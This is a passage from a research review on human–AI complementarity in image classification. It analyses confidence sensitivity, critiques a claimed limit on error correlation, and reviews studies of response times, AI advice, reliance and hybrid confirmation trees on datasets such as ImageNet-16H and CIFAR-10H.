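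The effect on the overall results is probably much smaller, since most images fall in ranges that contain many images. Testing on held-out images would have resolved this, as in the fourfold cross-validation that Steyvers and colleagues used. Li and Steyvers also do not compare personal curves with one curve for everyone. Their study supports the idea that informative confidence is useful, but it doesn't establish that fitting a separate curve to each person improves on the shared parameters used in 2022. A personal curve fitted to 200 images may be worse than a shared one. If someone rated only 20 images "low", the standard error of their accuracy at that rating would be about 11 percentage points. A compromise would start from the shared curve and move towards the personal one as data accumulate.

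### Is sensitivity a stable trait?

AUC also depends on how hard the task is. Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that people guess more often on a harder task, and even an ideal judge of their own certainty could not tell which guesses were right. Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found that, in all three data sets, AUC rose strongly as the task became easier. A participant may therefore have a high AUC simply because they are good at recognising distorted objects.

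Mixing easy and hard images raises the AUC further. A person with the average accuracy at each noise level could rate their confidence "high" for every image at noise 80 or 95 and "low" for every image at 110 or 125. These ratings would not separate right from wrong answers within a noise level, but their AUC over all 200 images would be 0.64. Some of that information is useful when combining the person's answers with the network's, but the network's confidence probably also drops as noise increases, so the person's ratings may add little.

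Raw AUC is still a reasonable measure for predicting how well a pair will do, because the rule benefits from informative confidence whatever its source. It is less suitable for judging who has better insight into their own accuracy. Psychologists often use the M-ratio for that, which compares the sensitivity shown by a person's confidence with the sensitivity expected from their task performance. The M-ratio also depends somewhat on performance, and Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials per person to estimate it.

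Rahnev also found that, with 200 trials, scores from odd and even trials correlated above 0.93 for every measure, but scores from different days agreed much less. The most consistent measure, the difference between average confidence on right and wrong answers, had a test–retest reliability of 0.65 with 200 trials and 0.75 with 400. Those figures come from 70 people making a two-way choice, so they may not carry over to 16 labels. They do suggest that a score from one session is an uncertain guide to how informative the same person's confidence will be a week later, which matters when using such scores to choose whom to consult.

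The reliability of the M-ratio may also depend on how a study collects confidence ratings. Among studies with at least 400 trials per person, Guggenmos found an average reliability of 0.83 when people gave their answer and confidence together, and 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards.

### 145 participants or 200

The count of 4,000 pairs, which would require 200 participants rather than 145, comes from Li and Steyvers's study. They report 145 participants in their description of the data, but in the next paragraph they pair the networks with "each of the 200 human participants".

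A mix-up with the 200 images per participant is still the simplest explanation. The program may instead have grouped the labels incorrectly, which would be a more serious error. Sorting the labels by their position in the session would give 200 groups of 145 labels, one from each person. Each "participant" would then be a mixture of 145 people, and the analysis would contain no individual differences. The spread of accuracy is evidence against this. Nearly all such mixtures would score between about 68% and 88%, but the lowest scores in the VGG-19 results are near 40%.

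If only the reported count is wrong, it matters little for the main finding, because precision depends mostly on the number of people and networks, not on the number of pairs they form.

### A claimed limit on error correlation

Guo and colleagues took over the 4,000 pairs and made a much stronger claim. They consider any rule that uses two members' answers and confidence, for a choice between two labels. According to their theorem, such a rule can beat the better member if and only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold ρ*. They give the threshold as

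ρ* ≈ e*(a₋ − a* + a*a₋)/(e_H e_M).

Here a* and a₋ are the accuracies of the better and the weaker member, e* is the better member's error rate, and e_H and e_M are the error rates of the person and the machine. If both have accuracy a, the formula reduces to a²/(1 − a). At 80% accuracy, it gives 0.64/0.2 = 3.2. No correlation can exceed one, so the formula rules out nothing for this pair. Its value exceeds one whenever a is above about 62%.

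Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy, where the threshold for error correlation, ρ*, is about equal to the members' accuracy, a. But they then use "ρ* ≈ a" for members with accuracy well above 50%. They give 0.8 as the limit for a pair with 80% accuracy, and conclude that two radiologists with 75% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.80 probably cannot gain from any combination of their answers and confidence. They also write that nearly perfect members need an error correlation close to zero, although a threshold equal to a would rise towards one as accuracy improves.

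### Latent correlation and error correlation

The theorem can be tested in the Gaussian model that Guo and colleagues assume. Their limit applies to error correlation, which measures how often two members are wrong on the same images. A pair's error correlation usually differs from its latent correlation, so the limit cannot be compared directly with estimates of latent correlation.

When two members each choose correctly between two labels 80% of the time, the best way to combine their answers is to add their hidden scores, which can be recovered from their answers and confidence. The pair's accuracy is then Φ(0.842 × √(2/(1 + ρ))), where ρ is the latent correlation and 0.842 is the value at which Φ equals 0.8.

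| Latent correlation | Error correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 84.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 81.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 80.3% |
| 0.97 | 0.83 | 80.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 80.1% |

The gain shrinks as the members become more alike, but it disappears only when the correlation reaches one. In the last two rows, the pair still beats its members even though the error correlation is above the supposed limit of 0.8. Gains this small would be almost impossible to detect in practice, so they are unimportant for most purposes.

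The proof mishandles disagreements. Guo and colleagues correctly observe that two highly correlated members disagree mostly when both are unsure, so the chance of picking the right one falls towards 50%. But if the members are equally accurate, always following the same one also succeeds on 50% of disagreements, so a rule that succeeds on 51% still does better than either member alone. The theorem also contradicts itself. Above the threshold, every rule must do strictly worse than the better member, but the permitted rules include always following the better member.

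Their formula for the pair's accuracy also fails a simple check. If two members guess at random between two labels, with independent errors, the formula starts from the better member's accuracy of 50% and adds half of the remaining 50%. This gives 75%, which no rule can reach by combining two random guesses.

Error correlation does limit the gain, because a rule that picks one of two answers can improve on the better member only on images that the weaker member alone classifies correctly. For two members with 80% accuracy, the share of such images is 16% multiplied by one minus the error correlation. A perfect rule would therefore gain eight percentage points with an error correlation of 0.5, and 1.6 points with a correlation of 0.9.

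If the members differ in accuracy, the limit on the gain can reach zero before the correlation between their errors reaches one. For a network that is right on 90% of images and a person who is right on 80%, this happens at a correlation of 0.67, the highest possible with those accuracies. The person is then wrong on every image that the network gets wrong, so no way of choosing between their answers can beat the network alone.

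### The reported gains

Guo and colleagues' results on ImageNet-16H seem to confirm the theorem. In the 2,153 pairs below their threshold, the combination beat the better member by an average of 4.2%. In the 1,847 pairs above it, the average gain was 0.3%, with a confidence interval from −0.2% to 0.8%. The correlation between predicted and observed accuracy was 0.94, and the predictions were off by 2.1 percentage points on average.

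The Gaussian model also predicts a smaller gain at higher error correlations, so this pattern does not favour a strict limit. Above the threshold, the interval includes gains of up to 0.8%. Testing one rule also cannot show that every other rule would fail.

The figures are also difficult to reconcile. For the pairs below the threshold, Guo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82.3% for their combination and 78.4% for always following the AI. The better member of each pair must on average be at least as accurate as the AI, so the gain over the better member cannot exceed 3.9 percentage points. They also report 79.1% for majority voting. In their proof, they break ties at random, which makes the vote's accuracy the average of the two members' accuracies. If they also did so in the test, people averaged 79.8%, so the gain could be at most 2.5 points.

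The printed formula does not fit the reported gains either. For 16 classes, Guo and colleagues divide a two-class threshold of 0.75 by √15 to get 0.19. Below that value, their accuracy formula implies that combining removes at least 40% of the better member's errors. If the better member is right on about 80% of images, the gain should be at least eight points, roughly twice the 4.2% they report. This formula therefore seems unlikely to have produced predictions with an average error of 2.1 points. The division by √15 is also doubtful, because the number of images on which exactly one member is right depends on the members' error rates and error correlation, not on the number of classes.

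Guo and colleagues describe their second data set, CIFAR-10H, as 500 images labelled by 50 participants, and report a correlation of 0.91 between prediction and observation. The 500 images are a small part of the full collection. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* reports that each person in the full collection labelled only 200 images, so the 50 participants could be artificial ones like those in *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction*, which merged the labels of many people into 50 complete sets. If so, they cannot show how real individuals differ. Guo and colleagues also do not explain how they measured people's confidence without individual ratings.

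They also report that pairs gain more when their members differ more in metacognitive sensitivity (coefficient 0.07, t = 5.73). Li and Steyvers published the same coefficient and t-statistic for the effect of a network's sensitivity on a pair's accuracy. The two regressions use different predictors, outcomes and adjustments for repeated participants and networks, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. This result should therefore not count as independent evidence that sensitivity helps.

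## Response times as a sign of uncertainty

A confidence rating takes an extra click, but a computer can time every answer automatically. People tend to answer faster when they are right, so response times might help identify which answers to trust. No published study appears to have used response times to combine a person's labels with a network's, on ImageNet-16H or elsewhere. Indirect evidence suggests that people are less certain when they answer slowly, but also that networks do worse on the images that slow people down, which could limit the benefit of using response times.

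### Why a slow answer can signal doubt

Psychologists often describe a perceptual decision as a race. Evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 points. On a clear picture of a bear, "bear" gains two points per step and "dog" almost none, so "bear" wins after about five steps. On a distorted picture, "bear" gains one point per step on average and "dog" gains 0.8. The race lasts about ten steps, and "dog" often wins because of random variation. People therefore answer more slowly and less accurately when pictures are hard.

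Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, built a network that processes the same image several times with slightly different random weights and adds up the evidence until one answer reaches a threshold. They compared it with 60 people who identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in visual noise. Each person saw 480 images twice, and the researchers recorded every answer, its response time and a confidence rating from 1 to 4. All 60 people took longer on the noisier digits, and right answers came faster than wrong ones. On average, people gave different answers to the two showings of the same image 36% of the time, so a person's answer depends on more than the image, and the response time might too.

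The pattern can reverse when people are in a hurry. The researchers asked participants to focus on speed in some trials and accuracy in others. When focusing on speed, people answered much faster but slightly less accurately. In terms of the race, they had lowered the threshold. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, found almost no difference in average confidence between the two conditions on this task (3.31 and 3.33), though they note that earlier studies usually found more confidence when people focused on accuracy. Confidence ratings best matched the gap in evidence between the two leading answers. A person with a low threshold can answer quickly even when that gap is small, so a quick answer doesn't always mean high confidence.

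### No direct test

ImageNet-16H appears to contain no response times, since Steyvers and colleagues mention none in describing the experiment. Mechanical Turk gives researchers each worker's completion time for a task, according to *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), but one total for a session of 200 images would not show which answers were slow. Anyone could check the public data files for more detailed timings.

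The main combination studies do not report using response times either, though the regression in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* could include them as one more input.

A 2015 method uses response times when combining labels from several people. As it merges the labels, it estimates how long a task should take and uses the time each worker spent to help infer the right label. Its tests involved linking names in a text to the things they refer to.

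Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) provide a closer comparison in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*. More than 1,200 people sorted images from HAM10000 into seven diagnoses. The researchers counted an answer as fast if it took no longer than that person's average, and as slow otherwise. They also simulated groups by randomly drawing several answers to the same image and taking the most common diagnosis.

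| Who answered | All answers | Fast answers only | Slow answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | 58.6% | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| Four non-experts | 64.9% | 65.9% | 56.0% |
| Eight non-experts | 68.5% | 68.4% | 59.3% |
| One expert | 68.4% | 74.1% | 55.6% |

Easy images do not fully explain the difference. Compared with all non-expert answers to the same images, fast answers were 2.8 percentage points more accurate and slow ones 6.2 points less accurate. This suggests that response time can help predict whether a particular answer is correct, beyond indicating how hard the image is, which could help when combining people's answers with a network's.

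However, keeping only fast answers barely helped groups of four and did not help groups of eight. A vote may already correct many of the mistakes that filtering by response time would remove. The simulation may also have hidden some of the benefit, because it could draw the same answer more than once and would do so more often from the smaller pool of fast answers. Rinner and colleagues used response time as a substitute for confidence, so their study doesn't show whether response time would add anything to a confidence rating.

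### Images that are hard for both

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared people with networks on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that CIFAR-10H is based on. They used 13 methods to train the networks on 40,000 images whose human labels included many mistakes, and tested them on another 10,000. The networks were right on 84.5% to 90.0% of the test images, and three sets of human labels were right on 81.9% to 82.8%.

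These labels came from CIFAR-N, a data set without response times, so Liu and colleagues took times from CIFAR-10H and averaged them for each image. People and networks were both less accurate on images that took people longer. The researchers show this in a graph but give no number for the strength of the relation. The two data sets also have no images in common, because CIFAR-N covers the training photographs and CIFAR-10H covers the test photographs. The researchers do not explain how they matched accuracy to response times across the two.

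Human accuracy depended much less on how confident the networks were. The fitted line has a slope of 0.11, so people were right on about 76% of images when a network's confidence was 0.5 and about 81% when it was 1. The networks' own reported slope of 1.00 is probably not a real measurement. The longer online version, *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), gives a slope of 1.0000 and an intercept that is zero to 15 decimal places. Regressing a variable on itself produces this perfect fit, so the researchers may have used the networks' accuracy in place of their confidence. If so, the human slope would still suggest that people do fairly well on images that networks often get wrong.

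Careless labelling could partly explain why images that are hard for networks are not much harder for people, even though networks do worse on images that people label slowly. People who click the wrong label by accident do so on easy and hard images alike, which weakens any relation between their accuracy and an image's difficulty. Human labels were wrong about 18% of the time in CIFAR-N but less than 5% of the time in CIFAR-10H, which fits this explanation.

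Liu and colleagues also tested a simple combination rule that did not use response times. It kept the network's label when the network's confidence was above about 0.6 and otherwise used the person's label. Adding a person raised the networks' accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while adding the best available second network raised it by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The best network gained the least from a person, rising from 89.95% to 92.66%. All 13 combinations of a person and a network were more accurate than either alone. However, the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold using the test images, which would make the gains look slightly larger.

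For a person paired with one of the weaker networks, a perfect rule, which gives the right answer whenever either of them has it, would have been right on 95.8% of images. The simple rule was right on 90.1%. Response times might help close that gap, but only if they help identify human mistakes that the network's confidence doesn't already reveal.

### A network's own processing time

Some networks can also spend more time on some images than on others. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained networks to process an image in up to five steps, with a penalty for relying on later steps. The networks learned to use more steps for ambiguous images, without training on human response times.

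The researchers then compared the average number of steps with the median human response time for each of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10H and found a correlation of 0.299. Because harder images could slow both people and networks, the researchers also controlled for how much people disagreed about each image, which reduced the correlation to 0.258. Even among the 3,565 images on which everyone agreed, the correlation was 0.213.

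A network may therefore provide some of the information in human response times, but the overlap is small, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the rankings. The correlation is also based on averages over 100 networks and about 50 people per image, and one person's time on one image would vary far more. The finding can't be applied directly to ImageNet-16H because each of its five networks does the same amount of computation for every image.

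### When following fast answers helps

Suppose a person answers half of the images quickly and half slowly, and 90% of the fast answers and 65% of the slow ones are right. A simple rule is to use the person's answers for the fast half and a model's for the slow half. The table shows how well this rule works with two models, each right on 78% of images overall.

| | Fast half | Slow half | Overall |
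|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Model A alone | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Person when fast, model A when slow | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Model B alone | 90% | 66% | 78% |
| Person when fast, model B when slow | 90% | 66% | 78% |

With model A, response times add six points. With model B, which struggles on the same images as the person, they add nothing. If f is the share of fast answers, the rule's gain over the model is

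f × (person's accuracy when fast − model's accuracy when fast),

and its gain over the person is

(1 − f) × (model's accuracy when slow − person's accuracy when slow).

Both gains are positive only if the person is better on the fast images and the model is better on the slow ones. It isn't enough for the person's accuracy to fall as response times rise. In the CIFAR-10 results, the accuracy of real networks also falls on slow images, which suggests that they are somewhere between A and B.

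A more flexible rule might still benefit with model B, since it doesn't have to follow the same member on every slow image. The 2021 rule, for example, could use one confusion matrix for fast answers and another for slow ones. Suppose the person's mistakes are spread evenly across the other 15 classes. A fast answer of "dog" is 135 times as likely for a dog as for a bear (0.90 against 0.10/15), and a slow one is only 28 times as likely (0.65 against 0.35/15). If the network gives "bear" 50 times the probability of "dog", the combined answer is "dog" when the person's "dog" was fast and "bear" when it was slow. With a single matrix for all answers, the ratio would be about 52, and the combined answer would be "dog" both times.

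This calculation assumes that the network's probabilities are equally reliable for images people classify quickly and images they classify slowly. If the network is overconfident on the images people classify slowly, the program should also give the network's probabilities less weight after a slow answer.

### Slow people and slow interfaces

Some people are always slower than others, so a two-second answer can be slow for one person and fast for another. Comparing each answer with the person's own average, as Rinner and colleagues did, largely corrects for this, but it requires some earlier answers from that person. People may also speed up with practice or slow down when tired, so the average should come from recent answers.

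Interfaces add delays that have little to do with doubt. Participants in CIFAR-10H clicked one of ten labels arranged around the image, and the median response time was usually between one and two seconds. Butkus and colleagues estimate that finding the label and moving the mouse could account for about a second of this. Some labels may take longer to reach than others, which could make "deer" answers look more doubtful than "cat" answers. Randomizing the label positions would prevent a consistent bias but could make labels slower to find.

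Online timings also contain errors and interruptions. About 9% of the answers in CIFAR-10H took more than three seconds, and some of the people who gave them may have looked away. Twelve of the 514,200 recorded times are negative. Taking the logarithm of response times and limiting the most extreme values would keep a few such answers from having too much influence.

How long people hold down a key may also be a sign of uncertainty. In *Response duration*, Zhou, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that people held the key down longer when they later reported less confidence. This was true for detecting faces, judging moving dots and placing American cities in the east or west, even after accounting for reaction time. A program could also record this measure without extra work, but the study did not test whether it improves combined human and AI classifications.

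Even a clean measure of response time may add little if the person also gives a confidence rating, since both reflect how hard the decision was. Response times are most likely to help when the ratings are too coarse. For example, if someone rates nearly every clear image "high", a long delay could identify the few answers that deserve less trust.

### How to measure what response time adds

A suitable experiment would record a label, a rating and a response time for every answer, and run a network on the same images. Researchers could then fit a regression for whether the person is right:

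log odds = α_p + β_r + γc + δz

Here α_p represents the accuracy of person p, and β_r the effect of rating r. c is the log odds of the person's label under the network's probabilities, and z is the response time relative to that person's average. The coefficient δ measures how reliability changes with response time among answers from the same person, with the same rating and the same support from the network. A negative δ would mean that the slower of these answers are less reliable.

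Response time can predict mistakes without changing many combined answers, so the researchers should also compare the accuracy of four ways of combining the human and AI answers: with neither confidence ratings nor response times, with ratings only, with times only, and with both. The difference in accuracy between using both and using only ratings is the added value of response time. They should test on new photographs, keeping all distorted versions of the same photograph in either the fitting set or the test set.

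The researchers could check whether response times add information by shuffling them among answers from the same person with the same rating and noise level, then fitting the combination again. If the combination is just as accurate with shuffled times, the real times add nothing beyond the person, the rating and the noise level.

The experiment would need many answers, because even ratings add at most about 1.5 percentage points when the network's probabilities are available. If adding response times changed whether the combined answer was right on 2% of images, for a net gain of 0.3 points, the standard error with 7,250 answers would be roughly 0.17 points, too large to establish that gain. ImageNet-16H has about that many answers at one noise level. With 29,000 answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.08 points, or somewhat more because several answers concern the same image.

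Researchers could start with existing data. The digit experiment has 57,600 answers with response times and confidence ratings, and Shekhar and colleagues have made their data and code public. But the experiment used only 480 different images, and handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs. CIFAR-10H has far more images and answers but no individual confidence ratings, so researchers could use it only to test whether response times help a program that has no other measure of a person's confidence.

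## What happens when people see the model's answer

In many workplaces, a person sees the model's answer and then decides, rather than a formula combining the two judgements. On noisy images like those in ImageNet-16H, people who see a network's answer do better than people working alone. But when the network is at least as accurate as people working alone, people who see its answer are about as accurate as the network. On other tasks, people often ignore good advice, and decisions have improved when a second person who had not seen the model's answer settled disagreements.

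### Three assistants on noisy images

In 2022, some of the Irvine researchers who created ImageNet-16H ran two experiments with 256 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 classes. They used eight levels of phase noise, from 0 to 170, and each photograph appeared at only one level. The assistants were three versions of VGG-19. Assistant A was trained on about a tenth of the noisy images, B on all of them once, and C on all of them ten times. Each participant worked with one assistant throughout, and the researchers did not tell participants how accurate it was.

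The advice appeared as a grid of the 16 labels, with darker shading for more probable ones. Participants chose a label, rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and then saw the correct answer.

In one experiment, 60 people saw the advice together with the image. They classified 256 images, alternating between 48 with advice and 16 without. In the other, 75 people classified 192 images. They answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

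| Assistant | Its accuracy compared with people's | Assisted accuracy, advice shown at once | Assisted accuracy, advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower | 57% | 56% |
| B | Similar | 62% | 61% |
| C | Higher | 68% | 65% |

The averages are low because they include images with very heavy noise, where people are close to guessing. Statistical tests found no evidence that the timing of the advice mattered, but each experiment had only 20 to 25 people per assistant, so the tests could easily have missed a small difference.

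### Whether assisted people beat the assistant

People working with assistant A were more accurate than either A alone or people without help, which is complementarity when compared with individuals. People working with B or C also improved, but only to about the accuracy of the assistant alone. The paper still describes this as complementarity because its definition here includes ties.

The gains may be small partly because people and networks tend to be unsure about the same images. The correlation between their confidence was 0.28 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.47 for C. At noise 110 or below, C was highly confident on only 14% of the images on which people had low confidence, so it often could not help much when people most needed it.

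In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers repeated the version with immediate advice on 132 people. They compared assisted accuracy with an upper bound, the accuracy of choosing the correct answer whenever either the unaided person or the network gave it. Assisted people came close to this bound on the published graphs, and the researchers concluded that their use of advice was nearly optimal.

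If people with assistant C came close to both this bound and C's own accuracy, unaided people must rarely have been right when C was wrong, and no method of combining their answers with C's could have improved accuracy much. Yet in the 2021 study, adding people's labels to a fine-tuned VGG-19 raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 5.1 percentage points. This suggests that combining answers by formula might have produced gains that assisted people missed. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different images, noise levels and versions of the network.

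The experiment with delayed advice produced 14,400 first answers, each with a confidence rating and the network's probabilities for the same image. These public data should allow a direct comparison between the 2021 rule, applied to those first answers, and people's final decisions, but the researchers do not report one.

### Inferring reliance without seeing the first answer

Someone who sees the network's advice immediately and gives the same label may have followed the advice or reached that label independently. The Irvine researchers built a statistical model to distinguish between the two possibilities.

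The model first uses the images that people classified without help. It estimates each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these the chance θ that a particular person would classify a particular image correctly. It then assumes that a person whose own answer differs from the advice switches to the advice with probability α. If the network is right, the chance that the final answer is right is

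θ + (1 − θ)α.

Suppose θ is 0.6, so people would be right 60% of the time without relying on the network. If they are right 80% of the time when the network is right, α must be 0.5, because they adopted the correct label in half of the 40% of cases where they would have been wrong.

Wrong advice also helps to estimate reliance. In the model, people's own mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 wrong labels, so someone with a 60% chance of answering correctly alone (θ = 0.6) would give the network's wrong label by chance only 2.7% of the time. If such people give it much more often, the excess counts as reliance.

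The researchers estimated 12 values of α for each person, one for each combination of three levels of human confidence and four levels of network confidence. People switched more readily when their own confidence was low and the network's was high, and they relied more on the more accurate assistants. The experiment with delayed advice, where the researchers could observe each switch directly, showed the same general pattern, which is good support for the method.

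The assumption about mistakes is weaker. A person and the network may both mistake a distorted bear for a dog without the network influencing the person. Suppose people would give the network's wrong label 20% of the time unaided and 30% of the time with advice. The true α would be 0.125, but the model's estimate would be about 0.28. Boidot, who reanalysed the data, argues that the table of reliance values needs refining to make sense of some unexpected results.

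### How close to optimal

The researchers also used the model to calculate the best and worst possible strategies, each a set of 12 switching probabilities. They generated many random strategies in between and ranked people's actual behaviour among them. The average participant's strategy beat 97% of the random ones for assistant A, 87% for B and 92% for C.

These rankings do not establish that people's accuracy was near the maximum. Most random strategies have middling accuracy, because good and bad choices in the 12 situations tend to cancel out. If all 12 situations mattered equally, a strategy could beat 87% of random ones with accuracy only about 59% of the way from the worst possible to the best, and 97% of them with accuracy about 66% of the way. In practice some situations matter more than others, which would raise the 59% and 66% figures, though not necessarily to near 100%.

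*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more informative benchmark, the accuracy an ideal decision-maker would reach using the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation. Unlike the perfect rule, it does not require knowing the correct answer in advance.

The conditions were also favourable. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, and they saw the correct answer after every image, so they could learn when to trust the assistant. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people also thought more carefully because they had to rate their confidence.

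### Showing or hiding the network's confidence

A 2023 follow-up by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested whether it helps to show people how confident the network is. All 135 participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. About half then saw the shaded grid, and the others saw only the network's top label. The advice again came from three versions of VGG-19, but this time the weakest had no training on distorted images.

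| Assistant | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Middle | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| Best | 14% higher | 30% lower |

With the worst assistant, a 23% drop in the odds of being right would take someone from 55% accuracy to about 48%. With the best assistant, a 14% rise in the odds would take someone from 65% to about 68%. People using the best assistant switched answers less often when they could see its confidence, but they were more accurate, perhaps because they could keep their own answer when the assistant was unsure.

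The least accurate assistant was also the most poorly calibrated, so its confidence may have misled people. The experiment cannot separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The grid also showed the network's second and third choices, which the single label did not, so the effect may not come from confidence alone.

The result for the best assistant is also uncertain because it compares one group of 20 people with another group of 21, and one group may have been slightly better at the task. The published interval barely reflects this, since it is about as narrow as it would be if all of their roughly 7,900 answers were independent.

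### Equally accurate assistants with different confidence

Li and Steyvers set the assistant's accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity themselves so that they could separate the two. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. That colour had 150 dots and each of the others had 100. After giving an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, participants saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. They did this 100 times and learned the correct answer each time.

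Four assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A fifth was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence was very informative. The last column below shows the result of Li and Steyvers's switch-point formula for each group, assuming that people are equally likely to be right on every trial.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Switch-point rule |
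|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

When the assistant's confidence was uninformative, people did no better than if they had always followed the assistant. When an equally accurate assistant's confidence had an AUC of 0.99, people beat the assistant by 12 points. People also made better decisions with the 55% accurate assistant than with the three 66% accurate assistants whose confidence was less informative, which confirms that real people can do better with a less accurate assistant.

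People came within four points of the switch-point rule in every group. However, the rule does not use people's own confidence ratings, so a fuller statistical combination would probably have done better. An AUC of 0.99 is also extreme, because it means the assistant's confidence almost perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The results for AUCs of 0.76 and 0.89 are probably a better guide to how much a real classifier's confidence could help.

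### Advice compared with a second person

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with a procedure that keeps human and AI judgements separate. In this **hybrid confirmation tree**, a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

The researchers reanalysed ten data sets with 41,809 human decisions about skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, reviews, news headlines and criminal rearrest. None used ImageNet-16H, and all involved a choice between two answers. ImageNet-16H has 16 labels, so the second person could choose a third label and leave the tie unbroken.

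The researchers estimated the tree's performance by combining the AI's answer on each case with the answers of every possible pair of unaided people. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

Explaining the AI's answer did not generally close the gap. The tree did better in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions with explanations, about the same in two and worse in three. All three exceptions came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people were right only 51% of the time without help, so the second person's answer was barely better than chance.

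### Why advice did worse

The difference comes from how people respond when they disagree with the AI. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, when the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while the independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person.

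Berger and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. The hit rate (HR) is how often people accept correct advice that contradicts them, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they accept incorrect advice that contradicts them. With p_H for the accuracy of an unaided person and p_AI for that of the AI, the accuracy of an advised person is

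p_H p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_AI HR.

The terms cover the cases in which both are right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent, the second person has the same chance of being right in either kind of disagreement, so p_H replaces both 1 − FAR and HR for the tree.

Two further numbers summarise how people respond to advice:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR) and c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)],

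where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong advice. A positive c means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative c a tendency to accept it. The table applies these formulas to the pooled rates.

| | Sides with a correct AI | Sides with an incorrect AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
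| Independent second person | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that advised people don't tell good advice from bad well enough and also use too little of it. On the pooled rates, reluctance to side with the AI explains most of the difference. The second person is hardly better than advised people at siding with the AI only when it is right, probably because images that mislead the AI also mislead people. If advised people kept their d′ of 0.43 but were as willing to side with the AI as the second person, they would recover about nine-tenths of the tree's advantage.

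What would have helped people varies between data sets. For the fake hotel reviews, they could have done much better just by following the AI more often, since it was right 87% of the time. For book reviews, they already accepted and rejected advice about equally often, and could have matched the tree only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

The signal-detection model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is weaker support than it appears, because the researchers estimated the hit and false alarm rates from the same decisions they used to test the model's predictions.

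*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* also finds that people underuse advice. The 643 people in its data, who answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help, gave the model's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The help raised their accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people using it. Better-calibrated trust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. More trust is not always better, because some distrust can partly offset double counting.

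### What the second person costs

The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, and in 34% on average across the data sets. For 1,000 cases, that means about 340 extra human judgements and, at the pooled gain of 4.45 points, about 45 more correct decisions, or one for every seven to eight extra judgements. Using the tree also took more human effort than giving people advice. Berger and colleagues did not test how advised people would perform if they could consult a colleague equally often.

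Whether the tree beats advice depends on the second person's accuracy. In five data sets where the same people worked with and without advice, the tree did slightly worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third. When the second person came from the most accurate third, the tree did better than advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. An organisation could therefore save its best experts for disagreements.

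On images that the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who saw the AI's answer. This could outweigh the tree's higher overall accuracy if mistakes on those images are especially harmful.

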